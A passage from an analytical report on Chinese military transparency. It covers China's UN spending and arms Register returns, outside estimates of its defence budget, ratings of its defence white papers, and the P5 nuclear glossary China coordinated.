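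China's record up to 2021 best fits the explanation that reporting was a low priority. China filed late, skipped two years, and resumed without explaining why it had stopped or started again. Its spokespeople continued to claim a perfect record, which suggests that they had not checked or did not expect anyone else to. If China had been carrying out a policy of withdrawal, it would have had little reason to submit its report for 2020 more than eight months after the deadline.

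China's failure to report since then is harder to attribute to neglect. UNODA emailed reminders to missions in New York in April 2024 and to missions in New York and Geneva in spring 2025. It also ran training workshops with SIPRI and offered its online reporting tool in Chinese. Given these prompts, not filing is at least a choice, even if the reason is only that officials in Beijing do not think the report is worth the time. There is no direct evidence that China has a policy of disclosing less, though it may have one, and such a policy would not explain the similar absences of Britain and the United States.

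### Silent lapse and declared protest

Other governments could do more about China's absence from the Register than they can about its absence from the spending report. When China left the Register, it named a condition for returning, which the United States eventually met. With the spending report there is no condition to meet, so other governments can send reminders and simplify the forms, as UNODA has done, but they have nothing to offer in exchange for a return.

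Yet an unexplained lapse can be easier to end. China stayed out of the Register for nine years partly because returning before the United States gave way would have meant backing down. It had taken no such position on the spending report, so it could simply start filing again in 2022.

A lapse is also much harder to notice. Reporters covered China's withdrawal from the Register in the month it was announced. To find the gaps in the spending returns, researchers had to combine several incomplete UN records. The UN also accepts returns that are years late, so there is no date after which a return is definitively missing. This lets a government claim that it is still taking part. Zhang and Wu made that claim for China to defend its openness about its budget, which they could not have done if China had publicly suspended its reporting.

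Like China, Britain and the United States have stopped filing reports for years at a time, and neither is known to have said it was protesting against the reporting system. The consequences were small in each case. The sharpest public criticism China received for 2023 may have been a line in the *SIPRI Yearbook*, where Wezeman and Wezeman named its missing report, along with those of Russia and the United States, among the year's most notable gaps.

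In 2007 China decided to report its military spending "annually", a more specific promise than most, and it does not appear to have withdrawn that commitment. When China suspended its Register returns, other governments at least knew that the earlier practice was no longer in force. The spending commitment formally remains in place, so they have to check each year whether China has kept it.

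## Chinese figures checked against outside sources

A government can file every year and still leave out most of what its neighbours want to know. Outsiders can test the completeness of China's figures in two ways. They can compare its Register returns with those of its trading partners and with SIPRI's database of arms transfers, or rebuild its military budget from other official documents. The arms transfer comparison is a poor check on China's figures, mainly because its biggest customer has stopped reporting. The rebuilt budget is more informative. It is about a third higher than the official one, and most of the difference is spending that the Chinese government publishes under other headings.

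### Matching exports with imports

Researchers compare returns line by line, where a line is one entry, such as the 23 tanks that Poland reported sending to Czechia in 2017. *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* (Wezeman, 2019) looked for the partner's entry for every line in that year's returns. Two lines match if they give the same weapon, in numbers within about 25 per cent of each other. If either side leaves out the type, roughly equal numbers in the category are enough. A Chinese entry of 40 tanks would therefore match an importer's entry of 45, but not one of 60.

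Exporters filed 306 lines in the Register for 2017, but Wezeman could compare only 81 of them with an importer's figures, and 20 of those matched. Another 141 had no counterpart, and 78 described items that did not belong in the Register or contained mistakes. That one-in-four match rate is lower than the 40 per cent that Chalmers and Greene reported in the 1990s, though the two counts may have used different rules. Governments differ over dates and definitions, and also over whether to report leases and loans. The United States leaves these out because ownership does not change, while importers often include them. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of deceit by China or any other country.

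The matching rules also make vague returns more likely to match. Because China does not name the types it exports, its entries only need to roughly agree with the buyer's on quantity. If China and the buyer each reported 100 missiles, the entries would match even if the two governments were counting different missiles.

SIPRI's database offers a third set of figures, drawn from open sources, and covers transfers that neither government reported. But it is not fully independent of the Register. If SIPRI uses numbers that only China has published, such as those for some armoured vehicles sent to Africa, its figures will match China's return only because SIPRI copied them from it.

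### Pakistan and China's other customers

The most important test is Pakistan, which received 61 per cent of China's exports of major arms in 2021–25, according to George, Djokic and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025*. China supplied 80 per cent of Pakistan's arms imports. Pakistan once filed regularly, and its return for 1997 listed a Chinese delivery that China had not reported. But Wezeman and Wezeman found that Pakistan had sent no return since its 2015 one. China now files, but there are no figures from Pakistan to check against China's largest flow of weapons.

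Iran's early returns always matched its suppliers' figures, but Chalmers and Greene noted that Iran often filed very late, after its suppliers had. Because most entries in the system disagree, perfect agreement suggests that Iran copied the suppliers' numbers or settled them with the suppliers in advance. In either case, the match would not confirm what China delivered.

China's remaining exports are also hard to check. It supplied 47 states in 2021–25, with Serbia (6.8 per cent) and Thailand (4.7 per cent) the largest buyers after Pakistan. South East Asian governments give full details of their imports when they file a return, but SIPRI (2024) found that they now seldom file one. About 13 per cent of Chinese exports went to Africa, where only seven governments filed a return for 2022. Other exporters have the same problem to a lesser degree. Half the lines in all exporters' returns for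 2017 concerned buyers that sent no return. The largest customer of the United States, Saudi Arabia, has never filed, but it takes only 12 per cent of American exports.

A better test may be possible in the next few years. George and colleagues list 90 Chinese combat aircraft, 11 major warships and 440 tanks and fire-support vehicles that foreign buyers had ordered or selected by the end of 2025. As China delivers them, researchers can check whether its returns include them, even if the buyers don't report them.

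### What the Register returns leave out

A neighbour cannot learn from a Chinese count of combat aircraft which fighters the buyer received or whether they were new. *Transparency in Arms Procurement* points out that the Register's categories also exclude transport aircraft, refuelling aircraft, air-defence systems and radars. China can leave all of these out and still follow the rules.

The larger gap is that China appears not to report its own forces' holdings or domestic procurement. Such omissions are common. *Transparency in Arms Procurement* counted 43 returns for 2018, of which 18 covered holdings and nine covered domestic procurement. Twelve governments described the weapons they held, including Japan and Britain but not China or the United States.

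This omission matters more each year because China is importing fewer arms. Its arms imports fell by 72 per cent between 2016–20 and 2021–25, and its share of the world total fell from 5.2 to 1.3 per cent, while its military spending kept rising. A flawless Chinese return on imports would therefore cover a shrinking part of what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, acquires. SIPRI (2026) reports that China tested prototypes of two new combat aircraft in 2025 and that its H-20 bomber reached initial operational capability. A return that covered only foreign trade would include none of these aircraft.

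China has also withheld data on its trade in small arms. Bromley, Duchâtel and Holtom (2013), in *China's Exports of Small Arms and Light Weapons*, found that China had never answered the Register's invitation to report these transfers, and that its expert opposed a separate category for small arms in the 2013 review. Using buyers' customs records, they showed that at least 46 states had imported military small arms from China in 2006–10, which China had not reported. China has since joined the Arms Trade Treaty, which also covers small arms. Other members may therefore now see Chinese figures, but the public cannot see those for 2024 because China restricted its report.

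American returns have serious gaps too. The return for 2022 omitted at least 17 combat aircraft, over a quarter of the known total. Researchers found the omissions because other public records showed the deliveries. Chinese exports leave fewer such records, so the lack of a similar list of Chinese omissions does not show that China's returns are more complete. George and colleagues also describe a marked increase in secrecy in 2025 about American arms sent to Ukraine.

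### Rebuilding the defence budget

SIPRI estimates China's military spending by starting with the official defence budget and adding military costs that China pays from other budgets. It published a revised method in January 2021. Tian, Lopes da Silva and Marksteiner, in *Global developments in military expenditure, 2020*, give the result item by item:

| Item, 2020 | Billion yuan | Running total | Basis |
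|---|---|---|---|
| Official defence budget, central and local | 1,292 | 1,292 | Published |
| People's Armed Police | 131 | 1,423 | Published |
| Payments to demobilised and retired soldiers | 149 | 1,572 | Published |
| Additional military construction | 0.1 | 1,572 | Published |
| Additional research, development and testing | 157 | 1,729 | Estimated |
| Coast guard | 11.8 | 1,741 | Estimated |
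| Arms imports paid for outside the defence budget | Nil | 1,741 | Estimated |

With rounding, SIPRI's total is 1,742 billion yuan, or 252 billion dollars. This is 450 billion yuan, or 35 per cent, more than the official budget.

Each addition involves a judgement. According to The Strategist's *China military watch*, China leaves out the People's Armed Police on the premise that the force handles only domestic security. SIPRI counts paramilitary forces that it considers trained and equipped for military operations. There is a good case for including the armed police, because the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, also controls them directly.

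Counting the payments to former soldiers is more debatable. SIPRI's definition of military spending includes pensions but excludes demobilisation costs and veterans' benefits, and the Chinese item seems to combine all three. Without that item, the gap would shrink from 35 to 23 per cent.

Research is the largest addition and the hardest to verify. In *China's military expenditure*, Perlo-Freeman describes how SIPRI estimated it for 2015. SIPRI started with the central government's science and technology budget, subtracted the spending that civilian agencies had published, and assumed that 90 per cent of the undisclosed remainder was military, which gave 135 billion yuan. Changing that assumption by ten percentage points would change the estimate by 15 billion yuan.

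SIPRI revised its method because China had reorganised its forces and changed how it budgeted for them. The coast guard, for instance, became a separate item. The old figures for 2015 and the new ones for 2016 are a year apart, but they show where the method changed most:

| Item (billion yuan) | Old method, 2015 | New method, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Official defence budget | 910 | 977 |
| People's Armed Police | 156 | 105 |
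| Payments to former soldiers | 70 | 98.4 |
| Additional research | 135 | 132 |
| Additional construction | 57 | 0.2 |
| Coast guard | Not listed | 6.9 |
| Arms imports | 10 | 1.7 |
| The PLA's commercial earnings | 1 | Not listed |
| Total | 1,338 | 1,320 |
| Gap from the official budget | 47% | 35% |

SIPRI's estimate for construction spending outside the defence budget changed most. SIPRI originally assumed this spending was 4 per cent of a national construction budget. China stopped publishing that budget, and from 2007 SIPRI extrapolated from earlier growth rates. By 2015 the estimate had reached 57 billion yuan. The new method uses official data, which show almost no such spending, so SIPRI had overestimated it for years while the budget was unpublished.

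SIPRI's new total for China's military spending in 2020 was about 8 per cent below what its old method would have given. The newsletter announcing the change, *Refined estimate of China's military expenditure, Biden's arms control ambitions, and more* (2021), still called China's limited transparency on specific categories a cause for concern.

### Higher and lower estimates

SIPRI puts China's spending in 2025 at 336 billion dollars, or 1.7 per cent of its economic output, and marks both numbers as estimates. Spending rose by 7.4 per cent after inflation, the largest yearly increase in a decade. CSIS sets SIPRI's figure beside the official budget and an estimate by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London. The other rows in this table come from the American debate:

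| Source | Year | Billion dollars | Above the official budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official budget | 2025 | 246.5 | |
| SIPRI | 2025 | 336 | 36% |
| IISS | 2025 | 341 | 38% |
| Pentagon | Stated in 2025 | | 32–63% |
| Fravel and colleagues, market exchange rate | 2024 | 333 | 44% |
| Fravel and colleagues, adjusted for prices | 2024 | 471 | 103% |
| Senator Dan Sullivan | Stated in 2023 | About 700 | About 200% |

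Official and outside figures used to be much further apart. In 2002 the Pentagon thought China might be spending four times its announced budget or more. In an older comment, SIPRI put its own estimates a little over 50 per cent above the official figure and doubted claims that true spending was double. CSIS suggests that the official numbers may now be more accurate. Better estimates also explain some of the narrowing, as SIPRI's construction figure shows. The Pentagon's range is still wide, at 330 to 450 billion dollars in its 2024 report, according to the Lowy Institute.

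The highest estimates depend more on how analysts convert yuan into dollars than on hidden spending. SIPRI uses market exchange rates. The alternative is purchasing power parity, a rate based on what money buys in each country. In 2017 a dollar cost about 6.8 yuan on the market, but according to the World Bank's price survey, 4.2 yuan bought as much in China as a dollar did in the United States. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute, used a rate of this kind to raise SIPRI's estimate for 2017 from $228 billion to about $467 billion, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

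Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024), in *Estimating China's Defense Spending*, argue that a single rate for the whole budget is a mistake, because China's cost advantage varies with what it buys. The World Bank's rate for machinery and equipment was 9.3 yuan per dollar, which means that such goods cost more in China than the market rate implies. At the other extreme, a 2019 study by the economist Peter Robertson used 1.2 yuan per dollar for military labour. The choice makes an enormous difference. Suppose China spends 68 billion yuan:

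- At the market rate, that is 10 billion dollars.
- At the economy-wide rate, it is 16 billion.
- At the equipment rate, it is 7 billion.
- At Robertson's labour rate, it is 57 billion.

Fravel and colleagues compared the labour rate with actual pay. A junior sergeant earned about 7,300 yuan a month in China and 2,730 dollars in the United States, which implies 2.7 yuan per dollar. This rate halves the advantage Robertson had calculated. Robertson later lowered the estimates, but the new versions attracted less attention.

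Fravel and colleagues also criticise other studies for counting unevenly. Some add the armed police and coast guard to China's total without adding the US Coast Guard, which the American defence budget also leaves out. One Heritage Foundation study removed research spending from the American figure and compared it with a Chinese figure that included extra research spending. Using the same categories for both countries, Fravel and colleagues put China's spending in 2024 at 471 billion dollars and American spending at 1,229 to 1,319 billion. An article in War on the Rocks used newer World Bank prices and got almost the same Chinese figure, 474 billion.

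The estimate by Fravel and colleagues has weak points. The World Bank's equipment rate reflects the prices of goods such as machine tools, computers and motor vehicles, and may misjudge what a Chinese shipyard charges for a destroyer. They acknowledge an argument for using the market rate for equipment instead. Their American total also includes 369 billion dollars for veterans, mostly a cost of past service. SIPRI rejects purchasing-power rates altogether, citing poor data and conceptual problems. Yet the two approaches give similar results. Fravel and colleagues calculate that China spends 36 to 38 per cent as much as the United States, and SIPRI's figures for 2025 put the share at 35 per cent. The claim that China spends 700 billion dollars has much less support than either estimate.

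### Definition or concealment?

China's defence ministry said in March 2024 that its defence spending was "open, transparent, reasonable and appropriate". This is partly justified, because the government presents a defence budget to the national legislature every year and later publishes what it spent. It also publishes the costs of the armed police, payments to former soldiers and additional construction. These made up 280 billion of the 450 billion yuan that SIPRI added to the official figure for 2020, so about 62 per cent of the gap is a difference over what counts as military spending. Anyone who reads Chinese budget documents can correct for that difference.

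The other 38 per cent, almost all of it research, is better evidence of concealment because China publishes no figure for it and SIPRI has to estimate it. The problem may be growing, since Fravel and colleagues report that Beijing has restricted economic and financial data it used to publish.

Other governments also pay for military activities outside their defence budgets. India pays its paramilitary forces through its home ministry and discloses little about its nuclear weapons. For the United States, SIPRI added 88 billion dollars, or 13 per cent, to the Pentagon's 690 billion for 2020, mostly for nuclear weapons and intelligence. The gap for China was 35 per cent. The two countries are closer in the share SIPRI had to estimate, which was about 10 per cent of the Chinese total and 6 per cent of the American one, where the unknown was military intelligence. Russia is far more secretive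 than China by this measure. Its "classified residual" made up around 79 per cent of its national defence budget in 2025, according to SIPRI.

China is more secretive about what the money buys. Its UN spending returns divide the total into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. In the mid-2000s each received roughly a third, and by 2024 equipment had reached 42.4 per cent. The returns do not show how much of that went on ships, aircraft or missiles. (CSIS now lists returns for 2022 and 2024, which the UN's July tables had evidently closed too early to include. Only 2023 is missing since 2020.)

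### What the checks cannot detect

SIPRI accepts national data unless it has convincing evidence against them, and China's official defence budget makes up 74 per cent of its estimate of Chinese military spending for 2020. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), an American research laboratory, says the IISS similarly starts with the reported budget and adds what seems to be missing. If China understated the budget itself, both estimates would be too low, so their agreement does not show that the budget is accurate.

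Analysts can also add only the items they know about. CSIS lists several costs that are missing from the official budget and are not separate items in SIPRI's table, including mobilisation funds and provincial spending on running military bases. Other items make the official budget overstate military spending. It covers disaster relief, which civilian agencies are supposed to reimburse, and offices and assistants for retired senior officers. Corruption also complicates the figures, because money that officials steal from a procurement contract still counts as military spending.

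The Register has a similar weakness. If China and a buyer both leave out a delivery, comparing their returns will not reveal it, and SIPRI will find it only if it leaves some other public trace. A match is also weak evidence when the buyer may have copied China's figure.

A more independent method would start with the weapons. During the Cold War the CIA had no usable Soviet budget data, so it observed Soviet equipment and activities and calculated what they would have cost in the United States. Fravel and colleagues make a simpler comparison, noting that the United States has more than twice as many modern combat aircraft as China, more than twice the naval tonnage and about two and a half times as many vertical launch cells, the tubes from which warships fire missiles. They consider this inconsistent with Chinese spending close to the American level. But both countries built these forces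 over decades, and China's budget was much smaller for most of that time. Such a count can cast doubt on a claim that China spends 700 billion dollars, but it is far too crude to show whether the official budget for a single year is correct.

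## What China's defence white papers disclose

Outsiders can estimate China's military spending and arms trade, but they depend mainly on its defence white papers for an official description of its forces. These papers cover subjects that the UN's forms leave out, such as doctrine and organisation. Their contents have varied a good deal from one paper to the next, and China has not published a white paper on national defence since 2019.

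### The series

China at first resisted foreign calls for openness about its forces, arguing that transparency helps strong countries at the expense of weak ones. The calls increased in the mid-1990s, when China expanded its position in the South China Sea and used missile tests to intimidate Taiwan. China published a white paper on arms control in November 1995 and its first on national defence in July 1998. Kiselycznyk and Saunders (2010), in *Assessing Chinese Military Transparency*, write that praise from Asian and Western officials for both papers encouraged China to publish a new one every two years.

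Erickson (2019), in *China Defense White Papers*, collected the whole series and reprinted the Chinese defence ministry's own list of what each paper up to 2015 disclosed for the first time:

| Published | Length (Chinese characters) | New, according to the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| July 1998 | 22,000 | A systematic account of defence policy |
| October 2000 | 24,000 | A detailed statement on Taiwan in the defence policy section |
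| December 2002 | 28,000 | The make-up of the armed forces; the number of aircraft in an air regiment |
| December 2004 | 31,000 | A cut of 200,000 troops |
| December 2006 | 25,000 | Thinking on nuclear strategy; a chapter on the armed police |
| January 2009 (the 2008 paper) | 30,000 | A chapter on each service; 30 years of spending data |
| March 2011 (the 2010 paper) | 29,000 | Joint operations; military law; confidence-building with Taiwan |
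| April 2013 | 15,000 | The size of the navy, the air force and the army's operational troops; the names of the 18 group armies; missile types |
| May 2015 | 9,000 | The armed forces' strategic tasks, with more weight on the sea |
| July 2019 | 27,000 | (Later than the ministry's list) |

The ministry listed only gains, but the table also shows that the two papers after 2010 were much shorter and had narrower subjects than the earlier ones, which were all general surveys. China returned to the general survey with the State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019), which has a chapter on spending entitled "Reasonable and Appropriate Defense Expenditure". The paper says little about nuclear and missile forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control* found no detail on them beyond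 the fact that the DF-26, a ballistic missile, had entered service.

China does not seem to have published a national defence white paper since 2019. In November 2025 it said it had published ten since 1995, which matches the table. In April 2026 the five newest white papers in NCPSSD, a Chinese academic database, were about Hong Kong, arms control, carbon emissions, Xinjiang and women. The gap is now more than seven years, and the longest earlier gap was about four. China does not appear to have announced an end to the series.

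### A scale for openness

American and Chinese officials used to argue about China's openness without making progress because the Americans compared China with the United States and the Chinese compared it with its own past. Kiselycznyk and Saunders, who worked at the US National Defense University, tried to give them a common scale. They defined military transparency as giving other countries enough information about capabilities and policies to judge whether a country's forces fit its stated goals.

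They adapted a template that Choi Kang, a South Korean defence analyst, had proposed in 1996 as a standard format for white papers in the region. Their version has 19 categories in seven sections. Each category has four possible ratings, and the criteria for two of the categories show how they work:

| Rating | In general | Armaments | Total personnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (none) | No information | Nothing on weapons | No figure |
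| Orange (low) | A list | "Fighters" | The total on active duty |
| Yellow (medium) | A description | "F-16 fighters" | The total, and the number in each service |
| Green (high) | Analysis or full detail | "150 F-16 fighters" | All of that, plus reserves or paramilitary forces |

Kiselycznyk and Saunders wrote the criteria before they read the papers. Two people rated each paper separately, and where they disagreed, usually by one level, they reread the criteria and applied their wording strictly. They rated all six Chinese papers from 1998 to 2008, then compared the 2008 paper with 13 others from the Asia-Pacific. They did not add the ratings into a total score.

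### How the 2008 paper scored

| Section and categories | Rating | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Security environment: international, regional, internal | Mostly medium; low on internal | China described world and regional trends but, apart from Taiwan, said little about trends at home. |
| National security goals: strategic, tactical | Medium | It rarely ranked its goals and left terms such as "new security concept" vague. |
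| General defence policy: doctrine, missions | High on doctrine, medium on missions | It explained its nuclear strategy and joint operations, but not what units would do in practice. |
| Major areas of concern: international, regional, internal | Low to medium | It named separatist movements but omitted the attacks in Tibet and Xinjiang in 2008. |
| Current defence posture: personnel, force structure, command structure, armaments | None on personnel, medium on command, low on the other two | It gave the number of army corps (18) but not of ships, and named no weapon system. |
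| Defence management: budget, budget trends, planned purchases | Medium on budget, low on purchases | It split spending three ways but gave no figures for research or for each service. |
| International activity: exchanges and exercises, peacekeeping | Among the best in the region | It listed exercises, exchanges and peacekeeping missions in detailed tables. |

(The study calls the rating for budget trends low in one passage and medium in another.)

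Ten of the 19 categories concern how a government sees its surroundings and what it intends to do, and only seven concern forces and money. Chinese officials have long maintained that openness about intentions matters more than about capabilities, so the choice of categories did not put China at a disadvantage. China still scored well only on doctrine and its activities abroad, and it scored worst on the information a neighbour would need to judge the size of a threat.

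The paper contained nothing on specific nuclear delivery systems or on how large China expected its nuclear force to become. Kiselycznyk and Saunders added that no official document had explained in any detail why China destroyed a satellite in a weapons test in January 2007.

One appendix to the State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in 2008* (2009) lists China's arms imports and exports in 2007, using the seven categories of the UN Register, to which China had just returned. The paper also divided defence spending between active and reserve forces for the first time, with figures taken directly from the report China had sent to the UN in September 2008.

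### Gains and reversals

Over the ten years, Kiselycznyk and Saunders found a "gradual but modest" increase in transparency. China's ratings on defence policy rose fairly steadily. Its rating on military exchanges improved in 2000, and its ratings on command structure and planned purchases improved in 2006. All three gains lasted, although the rating on purchases only reached the low level. Ratings on armaments, force structure and internal security stayed low throughout.

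Much of the detail appeared in only one paper. China described the structure of its air force at length in 2002 and that of the armed police in 2006, but did not repeat either description. In 2004 it wrote mainly about law and personnel management and left out almost everything about its current forces. China included a chart of the chain of command in the 2006 paper but not in the next one.

China may intend each white paper as an update, to be read together with the earlier ones. Australia, Brunei and Singapore have published such updates, but they told readers that they were updates. Outsiders cannot tell whether a Chinese figure from 2002 still holds, so Kiselycznyk and Saunders rated each paper on its own. If China does intend the papers as updates, these ratings understate its transparency.

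The size of the armed forces is the clearest example of a gain that China reversed and then partly restored:

| Paper | What China disclosed about the size of its forces |
|---|---|
| 1998–2006 | The total number of personnel, usually in connection with cuts |
| 2006 | Also how the relative size of the services had changed |
| 2008 | No total; only that the militia would shrink from 10 million to 8 million by 2010 |
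| 2013 | 235,000 in the navy, 398,000 in the air force, and the size of the army's operational troops |

The total number of troops is among the least sensitive facts a government can publish about its forces, and China had published it for a decade. Kiselycznyk and Saunders called the omission surprising and suggested that China might have been planning further cuts it had not yet settled. The 2013 paper gave more detail on the navy and air force than any earlier paper, but its army figure counted only personnel in operational units, so readers still could not calculate the total.

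Disclosure about spending has changed less. Before 2008, China gave almost the same limited information in every paper. In the 2008 paper it added a table of yearly spending back to 1978 and its reasons for the increases, but it did not separate the cost of buying weapons from the cost of developing them, or project future budgets. A commentator for the website China-US Focus was unconvinced by a later statement that personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment each took about a third of the budget.

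Using the same method, Saunders and Rustici (2011), in *Chinese Military Transparency*, rated the 2010 white paper lower than the 2008 edition. They found little new data, less on capabilities and modernisation than in earlier papers, and again nothing about specific weapons or nuclear forces.

In a 2011 commentary, Collins and Erickson listed what they thought China should have discussed in its white paper and rated each omission's importance to foreign analysts from 1 to 10. A ballistic missile designed to hit ships came first, at 9. Surveillance satellites scored 7, a test of a missile interceptor 6.5, the J-20 fighter 5.5 and the aircraft carrier programme 5. According to the US Navy, the anti-ship missile had reached the equivalent of initial operational capability in late 2010. That may have been too late for the white paper, but China had been developing the missile for years and had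 said nothing about it officially.

### China and its neighbours

Six of the 13 foreign papers were more transparent than China's, and the other seven were about equal to it or slightly less so. Eight of the 13 came from Southeast Asia: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Of these, only the Indonesian and Philippine papers were more open than China's overall. The other five came from Australia, India, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. India's was roughly level with China's, though not always in the same categories, while the other four did better than China's in five of the seven sections.

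Japan and South Korea ranked highest. Japan was the only country rated high in all four categories of current defence posture. It published the number of its major weapons, maps of where its units were based and the specifications of individual ships. The Japanese and Taiwanese papers also contained more information about China's military capabilities than China's own did.

Whether China's result is poor depends on which countries it is compared with. Chinese officials argued that a weaker country should not have to meet American standards, and China's result was normal by Southeast Asian standards. Kiselycznyk and Saunders thought Japan, South Korea, India and Australia were the fairer comparison, because China by then had the largest defence budget in the region. Their choice is reasonable, since a powerful country's secrecy worries its neighbours more. But they did not rate Russia or the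 United States, which publishes strategy reviews and budget documents instead of a white paper. Their study therefore does not show how China compared with the other large nuclear powers.

The method also favoured China in some ways. India published its spending by service, which China did not, but still got a low rating on its budget because the criteria required a breakdown by function. Australia scored poorly in several categories because the raters ignored the other official publications where it put the details. China published much less elsewhere on its budget and force structure, though some of its military costs appear in other budget documents.

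The papers' dates also complicate the comparison. The Philippine paper was from 1998 and Singapore's was from 2000, so China's papers from those years would have been a closer match.

### The 2025 papers

China issued two white papers in 2025 that bear on defence. CSIS's *What China's 2025 White Paper Says About Its Maritime Strategy* calls the May paper, on national security, the first official policy document on security, defence and geopolitical competition since 2019. The May paper links security with domestic development. China did not include it when counting its defence papers that November.

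That count appears in the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the first Chinese white paper on arms control since 2005. China listed the nuclear abilities it was improving, including early warning, missile penetration and survivability, but gave no number of warheads or missiles. A list like this would rate low on the 2010 study's scale. China called its nuclear force "lean and effective", as it had in the 2008 paper, although the arsenal has grown a great deal since then.

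The passage on spending has no figures. China described its budget as low, relative to its economy and population, compared with those of the United States and other military powers. It also repeated its inaccurate claim to have reported its spending to the UN every year since 2007.

On military AI, China said that humans should bear ultimate responsibility, that all relevant weapons should remain under human control, and that it "does not and will not" join an AI arms race. It mentioned a need for quality control and a way to respond to risks, but did not name any AI system it uses or give a budget for one. A duty to report AI systems or incidents would require that kind of detail.

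China also justified withholding such detail on nuclear weapons by arguing that each state should decide voluntarily how transparent to be, in light of its own conditions, and that openness about intentions and policies has the most practical value. Kiselycznyk and Saunders cite a Chinese statement from 2007 that makes the same distinction, so China has kept this position through a large change in its strength. The Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* concludes that China avoided any commitment on transparency or on limits to its nuclear forces.

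### Who are the papers for?

The Jamestown Foundation (2011), an American research institute, described the papers as "strategic messaging", written mainly for foreigners to reduce their mistrust of China's growing budget. China has described a similar aim. According to Xinhua's *China issues white paper on national defense in new era* (2019), the purpose was to help the international community understand China's defence. China also seems to have timed publication carefully. China-US Focus' *Being Open About Defense Plans and Managing Transparency* (2011) reports that China held back the 2010 paper until after it had announced the new military budget at its legislature's annual session. This doesn't mean the contents are false, and the Jamestown Foundation thought China deserved some credit for them.

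On a more hopeful reading, writing the papers changed how the PLA handles information. To publish every two years, officials have to collect figures, agree on wording and answer questions afterwards. The UN Register had a similar effect on some exporters, and there are some signs that the white papers did in China. In the 2000s Chen Zhou, an officer at the Academy of Military Science, coordinated drafts from several organisations. Earlier papers had covered the services unevenly, but the 2008 paper gave each its own chapter in a similar format. The defence ministry's new information office also held a press conference to present it.

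The evidence suggests that drafting the white papers changed the PLA's procedures, at least for a time, but not that it lastingly changed what China was willing to reveal. If the PLA's attitude to disclosure had changed, China would probably have kept publishing what it had already released. Instead, it left out the size of its forces in the same edition that introduced the new format, and it stopped issuing the papers after 2019. The habit of publishing also did not spread far within China. Kiselycznyk and Saunders observed that Chinese academics who wrote about their country's forces still had to cite Western estimates.

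Some passages seem to address the PLA itself. In the 2015 paper, China declared that its armed forces must abandon the traditional view that land matters more than the sea. Blasko, a former American military attaché whose analysis Erickson also reprints, thought this admission would affect everything from force structure to training and purchases. It was also useful to neighbours as a public sign that the navy would become more important, although China gave no number of ships.

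Other analysts treat the secrecy as deliberate strategy. The Hudson Institute's *The China Hedge* argues that China uses ambiguity to cope with a much stronger American rival. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, gives a less hostile explanation of China's nuclear secrecy. A country that has promised not to strike first needs an arsenal that can survive an attack, and revealing where its weapons are would make them easier to destroy. Rust suggests that a sudden end to the secrecy could be a bad sign, because it might mean China was abandoning its defensive posture.

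Both arguments imply that China would become more open as it grows stronger. Rust cites the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang, who thinks that a more secure arsenal may soon make China more willing to discuss ways of reducing nuclear risk. The white papers do not show this so far, because China was far stronger in 2025 than in 1998 but had not published a general account of its forces for six years. Weakness also does not explain well why China left out the number of its soldiers, though it may explain why it hid the location of its missiles.

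### What a score cannot show

Kiselycznyk and Saunders did not check the papers against other sources, so a detailed but false disclosure would have scored higher than a vague but true one. The 2013 paper listed 20,000 fewer troops in China's navy than the IISS did that year, and at least 68,000 more in its air force. The rating would be the same whichever figures were right. A low rating does not prove concealment either. Vietnam got one for peacekeeping because it had not yet sent anyone on a mission.

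Intentions are even harder to check. China has repeatedly promised in its white papers never to seek hegemony, but present facts cannot confirm a promise about the future. Outsiders can only check whether the forces a country builds fit its stated aims, and China mostly omits the capability figures they need to do this. Even full figures may not reassure a rival. Japan's 2026 defence paper runs to about 600 pages, yet Chinese state media still treated it as preparation for a military build-up, as 杨 (2026) shows in *Japan's new defense white paper seen as laying groundwork for military expansion*.

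## The nuclear glossary China coordinated

China had to agree on every definition in the P5 glossary with France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, whereas it writes its defence white papers alone and decides what to leave out. China also coordinated the work, hosted most of the meetings and presented the results to the UN, so the project is good evidence of how it behaves when it leads a joint transparency effort.

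### From scientists to governments

In 2006, after almost 20 years of discussing nuclear arms control, American and Chinese scientists decided they needed a common vocabulary because the two sides often understood the same term differently, even with good interpreters. The Chinese group drafted a list of terms, and the teams worked on it by e-mail and in joint meetings until November 2007. In April 2008, they published the National Academy of Sciences' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, which contains about 1,000 terms.

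The authors were close to their governments, though they were not diplomats. Eight of the ten Chinese members worked at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, or at an applied physics institute in Beijing. The US Department of Energy paid for the American work.

Most terms needed only a translation. When a term had several possible equivalents in the other language, the scientists wrote a common definition. When soldiers and diplomats used the same words differently, the scientists listed the meanings side by side, so they could include a contested term without settling the argument about it.

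At their first P5 conference, in London in September 2009, the five governments discussed sharing both definitions of nuclear terms and information about their doctrines and capabilities. According to the joint statements in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament (CBND)* (2026), they set up a working group on the glossary in Paris in 2011 and agreed on a China-led work plan in Washington in 2012. France led a separate effort to design a common format for national reports.

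The National Academies in Washington say the scientists' project led to the governments' one. The P5 did not mention the scientists' project in their forewords, but the two books share a Beijing publisher and some nearly identical headings, so the claim is plausible.

Experts from the five states met in Beijing every September from 2012 to 2014. The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2015) came out in April 2015 in English, Chinese, French and Russian. China submitted it on behalf of all five to that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which treaty members normally hold every five years. The covering letter is the Permanent Mission of China to the United Nations' *Note verbale dated 4 May 2015 from the Permanent Mission of China* (2015).

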